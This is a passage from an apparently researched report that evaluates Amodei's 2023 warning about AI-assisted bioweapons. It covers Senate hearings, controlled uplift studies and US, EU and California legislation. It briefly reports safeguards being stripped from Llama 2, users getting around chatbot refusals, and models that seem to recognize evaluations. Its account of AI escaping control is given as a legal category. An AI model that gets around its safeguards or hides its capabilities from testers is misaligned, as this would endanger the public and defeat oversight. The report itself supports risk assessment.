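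The transcript shows senators asking about a wide range of subjects, although Reuters reported that members of both parties had focused on a biological attack. Blumenthal's first question was about elections. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and badly paid contractors in Kenya. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and Nashville's musicians. It was Amodei who kept bringing up biology. His warning was the most striking thing anyone said that afternoon and understandably led the news, but most of the senators had come to discuss other subjects.

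Later witnesses built on earlier testimony. Amodei wrote in his testimony that Matheny had raised similar concerns in March, although Matheny had given them only one clause and one recommendation. Alstott, a second witness from RAND, told the Senate in September that his testimony built on Matheny's. This is normal in Congress, but it means that the three testimonies did not come from three separate investigations.

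### The closed forum

The argument continued in private on September 13, 2023, when Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, which was closed to the press and the public. Accounts of the discussion come from attendees who later talked to reporters.

By those accounts, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, said that his team had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 cheaply and within hours, and that the model had then given them instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who was also there, replied that anyone could find the same information on the internet.

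Both men could have been right, because they were answering different questions. Harris had shown that releasing a model's weights makes its safeguards easy to remove, which the second MIT experiment also supported. Zuckerberg was talking about the marginal risk of removing those safeguards, which would be small if the instructions were already online. But he was assuming that finding information is as good as having it gathered and explained, which may not be true for a beginner. The accounts also don't establish whether the instructions would have worked, which makes it hard to say how worried anyone should have been.

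Amodei had taken a middle position in July. He told the senators that some important knowledge was not available through Google, which goes against Zuckerberg's argument. When Blumenthal raised Meta's models, including the new version of Llama, Amodei said that for the open models released so far "the risks are relatively limited", but he objected to where the trend was heading. Harris's demonstration seven weeks later was about a model that Amodei, the leading corporate witness on bioweapons, had not considered especially dangerous.

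The companies had different interests in this dispute. Meta was giving its models away, while Anthropic was selling access to closed models. Harris had no model to sell, but his organization campaigns on the harms of technology. It would have helped if a microbiologist had examined Llama's answers and reported to the senators in public.

### More cautious witnesses

That autumn, two days after the White House issued its executive order on AI, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Semafor quoted the line alongside Amodei's testimony. Amodei had described people using AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, whereas Harris seemed to describe AI devising the weapon itself.

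Specialists in biology were often more careful. In a statement to one of the Senate forums, Alexander Titus did not deny that there was a risk, but asked how much AI adds to it "compared to a baseline". He was in effect asking for the information that Anthropic had kept private. Any of the earlier witnesses could have answered him with a comparison group, but none of them had one.

Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified on November 8. The hearing was about AI in health care, and the center's *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* describes "enormous potential benefits" as well as substantial risks, but he put his advice on the most serious biological risks first. He wanted a rapid assessment of whether the executive order would deal with "high-end biological risks" or whether Congress needed to act. He also proposed requiring developers to test models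 with significant dual-use risks and having a government agency audit the results.

Inglesby was more cautious about remedies than about the danger. He wanted the government to investigate the risk, and he wanted scientists to remain free to use AI for good purposes. Amodei had predicted when the danger would arrive. Inglesby's approach has the advantage of not depending on such a forecast, because a risk assessment is worth having whether the danger is two years away or ten.

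The Senate's December 6 forum on risk, alignment and "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" had a different tone. Bengio (2023) opens *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* with the pace of progress, recalling that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

Four insiders testified at the last of Blumenthal's six hearings, in September 2024. They were Helen Toner of Georgetown University, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, David Evan Harris of Berkeley, and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI. Saunders told the subcommittee that OpenAI's newest model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. His claim concerned an existing model and was narrower than Amodei's forecast of the year before.

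### Leach's study of the hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six of these hearings, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She classified the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of about three lines in each statement and grouped them into themes. She was looking for beliefs about AI that technology industry witnesses expressed and senators took up.

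She found three beliefs: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were advancing American values. Together, she argues, these beliefs made present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage seem worth accepting, and made strict regulation seem futile or unpatriotic.

Her analysis does not mention biological weapons, even though her material included Amodei's testimony, so it is not evidence about whether the biological warnings were accurate or how much time they took up. But she noticed that senators often repeated the industry's claims about benefits without the original qualifications, for example by presenting the hope of curing cancer as a use of AI. Blumenthal did the same with the biological warning when he shortened Amodei's estimate of two to three years to two and then suggested it might be less.

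Her claim that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry needs some care. At one point she counts industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants", but her table lists 21 people. Eight of them worked only in the industry. The number rises to ten with Bengio and Gary Marcus, whom she lists under both academia and industry, and to 13 with the three former insiders. Industry's share is therefore between 38 and 62 percent, depending on who is included. More important for the bioterrorism example, none of the 21 people is listed with an affiliation in biology, medicine or biosecurity.

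Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, so readers can't tell how common each belief was or how many statements went against it, as some did. She says Blumenthal's belief in inevitability made him unwilling to consider slowing AI down or limiting the companies' power, yet he opened the July hearing by calling for a licensing regime and a new agency with real enforcement powers. Amodei's remark that a slowdown might be necessary doesn't fit her account of the industry either.

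### After 2024

The two to three years in Amodei's warning ended between July 2025 and July 2026. Only experiments on what novices can now do with AI can show whether he was right. By April 2025, OpenAI had announced that its models were approaching its "high risk" level for biology. When the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security testified on AI and biology again that December, the warning could therefore rest on what a developer said about its current models rather than on extrapolation from much weaker ones. Congress was still relying on companies to assess their own products, as it had when Amodei offered his private briefings.

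## How the warnings compare with experiments on AI assistance

A fair test of Amodei's forecast has to compare people who use AI with similar people who use only the internet, and the MIT classroom exercise did not make that comparison.

The test also needs enough people. Suppose that 5 percent of novices can complete a task with the internet alone and that AI doubles this to 10 percent. In a trial with 75 people in each group, about four would succeed without AI and seven or eight with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. "No significant difference" in such a trial means that chance could explain the results, but people often misread it as proof that AI made no difference.

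Researchers should also state in advance what will count as success, because anyone who measures enough things will find that AI users did better at some of them. The task has to be close to what an attacker would need to do, but that is expensive to arrange, and most studies have used written answers instead.

A written answer can be correct but of little use. A chatbot can explain how to measure a small amount of liquid with a pipette. But when Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, so few could do this accurately at first that the researchers relaxed the entry requirement on the second day. Cells also die for reasons a beginner may not notice or know how to ask about. Written tests can also understate how much a chatbot helps, since someone who gets stuck in a laboratory can go back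 to it with a photograph and a better question.

### The first controlled studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early comparison of this kind, which RAND ran using language models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three played would-be attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet and eight also had one of two unnamed language models.

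Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores, so a team could not make up for unworkable biology with good logistics. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations, which gave it 2.37 overall, below the 2.88 that a simple average of the two scores would have given.

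Plans from teams with AI scored an average of 3.30, and plans from teams without it averaged 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

The study's 45 participants produced only 12 plans for the main comparison, and the teams varied a great deal. An extra team of language-model specialists, which joined late, scored 5.24, the highest score. Mouton and colleagues attributed this more to diligent reading of published research than to the chatbot. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) highlighted their conclusion that a team's makeup seemed to matter more than its access to AI. That is plausible, although the late team had an advantage because it skipped a round of discussion among the experts that had lowered the other plans' scores by more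 than half a point on average.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its teams went back to searching the internet. The study therefore tested chatbots with their safeguards on and provides little evidence about what the same models could do without them. It also involved no laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities, but 12 plans are too few to establish this, and the researchers said they had not measured how far beyond those abilities it was.

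OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, who worked individually instead of in teams. Half of each group had the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants answered questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, wrote the questions and graded the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI. One co-author was Rocco Casagrande, who had taken the test tubes to the White House the year before.

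Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI used a stricter threshold than the usual 5 percent to account for the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups allow up to 50 comparisons, and at the usual threshold two or three would appear significant by chance. The researchers add in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested nothing else.

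OpenAI also argues that missing a real danger in this field is worse than raising a false alarm. That is a good reason to act even though the evidence remains weak.

The difference between experts and students is hard to interpret. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, whereas the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology, or because their version refused less. The exercise also took most people about three hours, and real attackers would have longer.

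The most awkward finding for people who warn about chatbots was that dangerous information was easier to find online than the researchers had expected. This fits Zuckerberg's objection at the Senate forum better than Amodei's claim that some of the knowledge was not on Google. Because bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI thought the obstacle was more likely to be a lack of laboratory access or expertise than a lack of information.

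### The review of December 2024

By the end of 2024 there were barely enough of these studies to review. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) listed four in which people tried to get dangerous help from chatbots: the MIT exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and a test of Claude 3 that Anthropic had described only briefly. They concluded that information from the chatbots available at the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed.

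The review reached a similar conclusion about biological design tools, which still made basic errors, needed skilled users and had too little good data to learn from. This conclusion has held up less well, because scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute later used genome models to produce working viruses. However, those scientists had exactly the skills that the review says such tools require.

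The review's table slightly oversimplifies the chatbot studies by stating that every study with an internet comparison found a "non-significant increase in risk". RAND's AI teams did slightly worse than the others, and Anthropic, which reported "minor uplift", had not published enough to show whether the result was significant. Peppin and colleagues point out that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in most of the studies, so a flaw in its methods could have affected several results.

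Peppin and two of his co-authors work at Cohere, a company that develops language models, and another co-author works at the AI company Mistral. Companies like these have a commercial reason to prefer lighter rules, just as Anthropic may have a reason to prefer stricter ones. Most of the co-authors, however, came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and anyone can check that the MIT exercise had no comparison group.

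People who cite the review as debunking the warnings tend to leave out its caveats. Peppin and colleagues wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk, and that they were drawing no conclusions about future models. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They wanted researchers to study every step from an attacker's intention to a release, and to pay more attention to models trained for biology. They also reported OpenAI's finding that its o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat, but not beginners, who lacked laboratory skills.

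### What changed in 2025

About four months after the review came out, SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical know-how that earlier quizzes had missed. Its questions are about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Each one has 4 to 10 statements, and the test taker must pick out all the true ones, so guessing rarely works; with ten statements, a random guess has about a one in a thousand chance of being right. The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of them, even on questions in their own specialties.

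This result seriously weakened the view that tacit knowledge would keep novices out. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call such knowledge tacit only because nobody can keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, whereas a language model can. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb.

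The bomb example shows what a determined person can learn alone, but it does not involve living organisms, whose unpredictability is why Lentzos and colleagues emphasized tacit knowledge. A troubleshooting test cannot settle the matter either, because someone else has already noticed the problem and described it in expert language.

The companies responded before anyone had run a large laboratory trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter safeguards than it had used before. It called this a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to require them. Part of the evidence came from its own trials, in which novices with Claude did notably better on a task about acquiring bioweapons. Some studies of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

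OpenAI did much the same. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's "High" level for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. The next month OpenAI applied that classification to its new ChatGPT agent, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI explained its general approach by saying it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be.

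These decisions were reasonable because the harm could be enormous and safeguards are relatively cheap. But the companies were taking precautions because they were unsure of the risk, so people are wrong to cite the decisions as proof that chatbots can train bioterrorists.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong and colleagues made the missing measurement in an experiment with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Each person worked alone in a laboratory near Boston for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them both AI and the internet and the other 76 only the internet. The AI group could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

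The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Together they approximate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the main outcome beforehand, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent). This difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

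So few people finished that the main result was unlikely to be decisive. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore combined the results of all five tasks, the other two being pipetting and a measurement task, in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced their chance of success by about a quarter, to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86 percent. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether AI gives novices a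 useful advantage, but its results make a tenfold advantage on tasks like these very unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

There were other signs of modest help. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI users also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. If real attackers had more than eight weeks, this extra progress might eventually let them finish the work.

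Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. The heaviest users of AI were not more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The trial gives mixed support to the usual conclusion that tacit knowledge was the main barrier. The popularity of YouTube fits that conclusion, but more than half of the novices managed to grow cells without AI, a task that is supposed to depend on a trained eye and careful hands. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be much harder. Tacit knowledge also doesn't explain the poor results on the DNA task, which required people to analyze genetic sequences and choose the right materials. The chatbots often got these wrong, and better models could plausibly correct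 such failures of knowledge and reasoning.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a prepared laboratory and materials on hand, and they didn't have to avoid the police or combine the separate tasks into one project. These differences limit what the results imply about an attack, but they applied to both groups, so they are a bigger problem for the absolute success rates than for the comparison between the groups.

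The nonprofit Active Site ran the study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. Righetti, who built the risk model with six quantities, was a senior author.

### Findings from 2026

The on-screen study by Zhang and colleagues came out in the same month as the laboratory trial and used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but its results look very different. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI-assisted novices also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

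The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. This suggests that the participants were largely passing on the model's answers, and sometimes making them worse. The study is therefore strong evidence about what chatbots know but weak evidence about what their users can do. The same ten people also answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, while another 47 did the programming tasks. The 4.16 figure measures accuracy on a test and the 1.4 figure measures success in a laboratory, so the two are only roughly comparable. Still, with models of the same generation, the gain from AI was large on the test but small and uncertain in the laboratory.

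Nearly 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three in the main comparison | Write an attack plan | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant | RAND |
| OpenAI | 100 individuals | Answer written questions | 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students out of 10, not significant | The developer, with outside graders |
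| Zhang and colleagues | 57 individuals | Solve problems on screen | 4.16 times as accurate | Scale AI and SecureBio |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 individuals | Work in a laboratory | 5.2 percent finished, compared with 6.6 percent without AI | Active Site, partly with industry money |

Google and Anthropic also asked experts to try to get dangerous help from newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Transformer, the models generally made experts faster but confused novices, because they agreed too readily, left out details and showed poor judgment about strategy. These findings come from the developers themselves. The two February studies are easier to trust because they came from outside the companies, but both used older models.

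One test of Opus 4.6 was partly independent, since SecureBio designed it but Anthropic reported the result. It assessed whether a model could help someone get past the safety checks on orders of synthetic DNA. Every model Anthropic tested managed part of the task, but none could reliably do all of it.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under the same safety level as Opus 4 but cited the model's "demonstrated capabilities", a firmer reason than the precaution it had cited in 2025. Yet it also admitted that it was not sure how gains on its tests translated into the real world. In December 2025, OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, but Righetti quotes an OpenAI post from earlier that year that had already used the phrase about the company's models. Models also increasingly seem to recognize when someone is testing them, so their answers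 may not show what they would do for an ordinary user.

### Grading the July 2023 forecast

Amodei warned of "a substantial risk" that AI would supply "all the missing pieces" within three years if safeguards were not added. The absence of an AI-assisted pandemic by July 2026 does not refute him, because a substantial risk may not come true and because companies did add safeguards. The fairest evidence comes from tests of models with their safeguards off or easy to get around, and these tests support some parts of his forecast better than others.

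He was largely right about knowledge. By 2025 a chatbot could beat most virologists at troubleshooting in their own field, and novices with chatbots could beat experts on several tests. But "all the missing pieces" was too strong, at least for mid-2025, since the chatbots in the laboratory trial kept choosing the wrong DNA sequences. The information may also have been easier to find than he believed, given how much OpenAI's participants found online. None of these studies tested whether AI could identify a virus capable of starting a pandemic, which Esvelt considered the most important gap.

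Amodei's forecast remains unproven on practical success. The only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit, but it took place at the very start of the period he had named. Models improved a great deal over the following year, and novices probably became better at using them. The 5.2 percent supports the view that he was wrong, though the 21 steps out of 22 could mean he was a year early. His forecast did better than a prediction that chatbots would never help, but the trial does not support his remark to Hawley about "a really bad time" in 2025 or 2026.

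The forecast's weakest claim so far is that AI would let a wider range of people mount a large attack. Righetti's sevenfold rise in risk depends on another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates being able to make a virus, and on satisfactory attack plans. In the laboratory trial, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's. The trial was too small to rule out Righetti's scenario completely, because the top of its range for the main outcome is a gain of just over 10 points. The best attack plan in the RAND study scored 5.24, below the 7 needed for a satisfactory plan, though nobody in that study had a model from after 2023.

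The limited evidence suggests that AI extends the abilities of trained people first. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for a Transformer article worried more about sophisticated actors than novices, and thought a disgruntled virologist would gain more from AI than a random person with a grudge. The article's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, but understood little of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to remove that difficulty within a few years, and most of the design tools are already free to download.

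In a 2026 essay, Amodei still described the danger conditionally, writing that if many malicious but otherwise average people had "an easy way to kill millions of people", sooner or later one of them would use it.

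## How the example entered laws and government policy

Before novices in the Boston laboratory trial started work in June 2025, President Biden had written AI-assisted bioweapons into an executive order, President Trump had revoked it, and California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar clause. Most laws and proposals on AI's gravest dangers name biological weapons, but usually as one item in a list, and none of the main definitions of these dangers requires a pandemic.

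### The first bill and the executive order

Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023) a week before Amodei testified. It would have required the federal official in charge of health preparedness to assess whether AI could help people develop, intentionally or not, "novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons, or chemical weapons". The bill treats the danger as an open question, much as Titus later urged the Senate to do.

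In *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), Markey's office cites "increasing warnings" about attackers with limited technical knowledge, but does not say who gave them. Four organizations endorsed the bill: the Institute for Progress, the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They work on biosecurity, weapons or science policy, and none is an AI-safety nonprofit. AIP's page on the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists no action after the bill was introduced.

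*Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, went further and imposed duties on companies. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its first example of such a threat is making it much easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other two are powerful cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight".

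Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Until federal guidance on testing was ready, they had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This interim requirement also covered tests related to software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication, but did not mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

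The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations for most models, but a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The definition describes models trained on "broad data" with at least tens of billions of parameters, so the drafters presumably added the lower threshold to cover specialized design tools. Together, the definition and the lower threshold address both dangers, a novice using a chatbot and a scientist using a design tool.

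A separate section, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate the danger and the Pentagon to commission a study from the National Academies. It also required the White House science office to write standards for how suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund biology would then require their grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the standards. The office published the standards in April 2024 as the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024). Screening would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

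There is little direct evidence that AI-safety nonprofits shaped the order. The CAIS summary of the *Overview* also warns that AI could help "non-experts" make biological weapons, but the word is too common to show that anyone copied it. Casagrande had briefed White House officials that spring, and Amodei said Anthropic had briefed officials too. This suggests that Casagrande, a consultant, and Anthropic had at least as much access as the nonprofits, though the briefings do not prove that either influenced the text.

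### The Bletchley Declaration and the EU's AI Act

Days after Biden signed the order, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The signatories say they are "especially concerned" about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" and about AI amplifying disinformation, but they do not mention biological weapons. Risks in biotechnology could include terrorism, a state weapons program or a laboratory accident, and the broad term was probably easier for so many governments to accept.

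The declaration attributes these risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same 14 words appear in the EU's AI Act of 2024, in *Recital 110* (European Commission), which explains what the law means by systemic risk. The recital then lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways AI could lower "barriers to entry" for weapons, in language close to that of the American order. It presents the whole list as what "international approaches have so far identified". Some of the apparent agreement among governments therefore comes from drafters borrowing from one another, as also happened with the published risk lists.

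The weapons are second among the recital's eight items, which also include bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. The code of practice, which advises companies on how to comply, lists the weapons among only four systemic risks. Chin lists the other three as offensive cyber abilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

### The Romney framework

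In a 2024 letter, U.S. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed the strictest American scheme. Developers would need a federal license before releasing the most advanced models. They would also have to protect against four "extreme risks", which covered the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons but not loss of control.

Among the letter's 28 footnotes, those on biology cite the MIT classroom exercise, Casagrande's statement to a Senate forum, a 2023 report from RAND and a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The senators say these findings show that some models could help people develop bioweapons. RAND had by then also published its controlled comparison, which found no advantage from AI, but the letter does not mention that result.

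The senators acknowledged the main objection, that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online. They answered that the danger becomes clearer when one tool gathers the knowledge and makes it "accessible to non-experts who may be using simple prompts". That was a reasonable hypothesis in April 2024, but the classroom exercise had not tested it.

None of the letter's footnotes cites an AI-safety nonprofit. Two months before the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) published a policy brief on AI and chemical and biological weapons. The brief drew on the drug-discovery experiment, but only its timing links it to the letter.

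The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety nonprofit, thought the senators had left out the most important danger. In *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (MIRI, 2024), it called their proposal "an excellent first step" and asked them to add tests for models that act on their own. Such a model could cause harm even if its user meant well, and could do so during training, so requiring a license at release might be too late. MIRI added that these tests would be harder to design than tests for misuse, because evaluators would have to find out everything the model is capable of, not just what a person can get it to do.

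MIRI's response suggests that including bioweapons in a bill was not enough to satisfy AI-safety nonprofits. MIRI also noted that measures to stop people from stealing a model would, at least at first, also help stop the model from copying itself elsewhere.

### California and New York

The strongest evidence of nonprofit influence comes from California, where a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help write it. The legislative analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) lists three sponsors for Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

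The committee's analysis quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The opening pages of the analysis recommend the bill mainly as protection against "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", without mentioning bioweapons. The analysis also says that GPT-4 probably could not cause the harms in the bill, which applied only to models trained with about ten times as much computing power as any at the time.

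The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) lists four kinds of "critical harm". The first is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties. The second and third are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model commits with little human supervision, if either causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The fourth is any other harm of comparable severity.

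The bill excluded harm from information that is "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". The definition therefore counted only marginal risk, so a developer would not be responsible for an answer that anyone could have found elsewhere. It isn't clear whether the exclusion would cover a chatbot's explanation of a virology paper that an ordinary person could download but not understand. This kind of help was the main concern of the Romney letter.

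SB 1047 passed the Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 15 (CalMatters, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not discuss biological weapons. He objected to regulating models by size, because "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous. His objection had merit for biology, since SB 1047 lacked the executive order's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

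Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says adopted key elements of a report by a state working group of experts. The new law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the first way a model can do this is by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The others are carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control.

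This threshold is far below the toll of a pandemic. The Tokyo subway attack, which killed 13 people and injured thousands, might have met it, depending on how many injuries counted as serious. The anthrax letters would not have met it on casualties, since they killed or injured 22 people. The phrase "expert-level assistance" is also broader than the executive order's "non-experts" because it describes the help, not the recipient, so it would include help to a trained scientist.

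Encode, formerly Encode Justice, co-sponsored SB 53 but told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, CalMatters). Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it and argued for a national policy. The nonprofits therefore had a documented role in SB 53, but so did the governor, his experts and at least one company.

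New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, began with a narrower standard. While the act was still a bill, *California's SB 53* (Future of Privacy Forum) noted that it covered a harm only if the harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This would be hard to show for bioterrorism, because even if a chatbot gave dangerous help, someone would still have to want to carry out an attack and succeed, and both are rare.

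### What the example does in a statute

In the executive order, SB 1047 and SB 53, a developer becomes subject to the rules mainly by training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of what the model knows about viruses. The list of harms, which includes bioweapons, then determines what the developer has to test for, guard against or report.

Many of the resulting duties apply to every harm on the list. SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a model, to secure its weights and be able to shut it down. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from their internal use of a model. These summaries could reveal a system escaping control, but they have little to do with terrorists, who would not normally have access to an unreleased model. Amodei recommended this kind of design to Hawley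 in 2023, when he described testing as scaffolding for other concerns.

Deleting biological weapons from any of the three would leave nearly all of these duties in place. The example adds a harm that legislators can picture and specialists know how to look for. A developer can hire virologists to question a model, but there is less agreement on how to test for loss of control. However, the duties do not automatically extend to other dangers. Under the Romney framework, officials deciding on a license would have considered only the four kinds of weapon.

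The table compares the main texts by where they put biological weapons and what connects them to AI-safety nonprofits.

| Text | Place of biological weapons | Link to AI-safety nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Markey and Budd's bill | The subject of the bill, with chemical weapons | None among its four endorsers |
| Executive Order 14110 | In the first of three examples | Timing and a common phrase |
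| Bletchley Declaration | Not named, only "biotechnology" | Timing |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | In the second of eight items | Indirect, through wording shared with other governments |
| Romney framework | First of four risks | None in the footnotes; MIRI asked for a broader scope |
| SB 1047 | In the first of four harms | Sponsorship by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| SB 53 | In the first of three kinds of conduct | Co-sponsorship by Encode, an advocacy group |

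### Federal policy since 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the reporting duties and the lower threshold for biological models. DNA screening had broader support. In May, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that kept the screening condition on federal funding and called for a revised framework by August.

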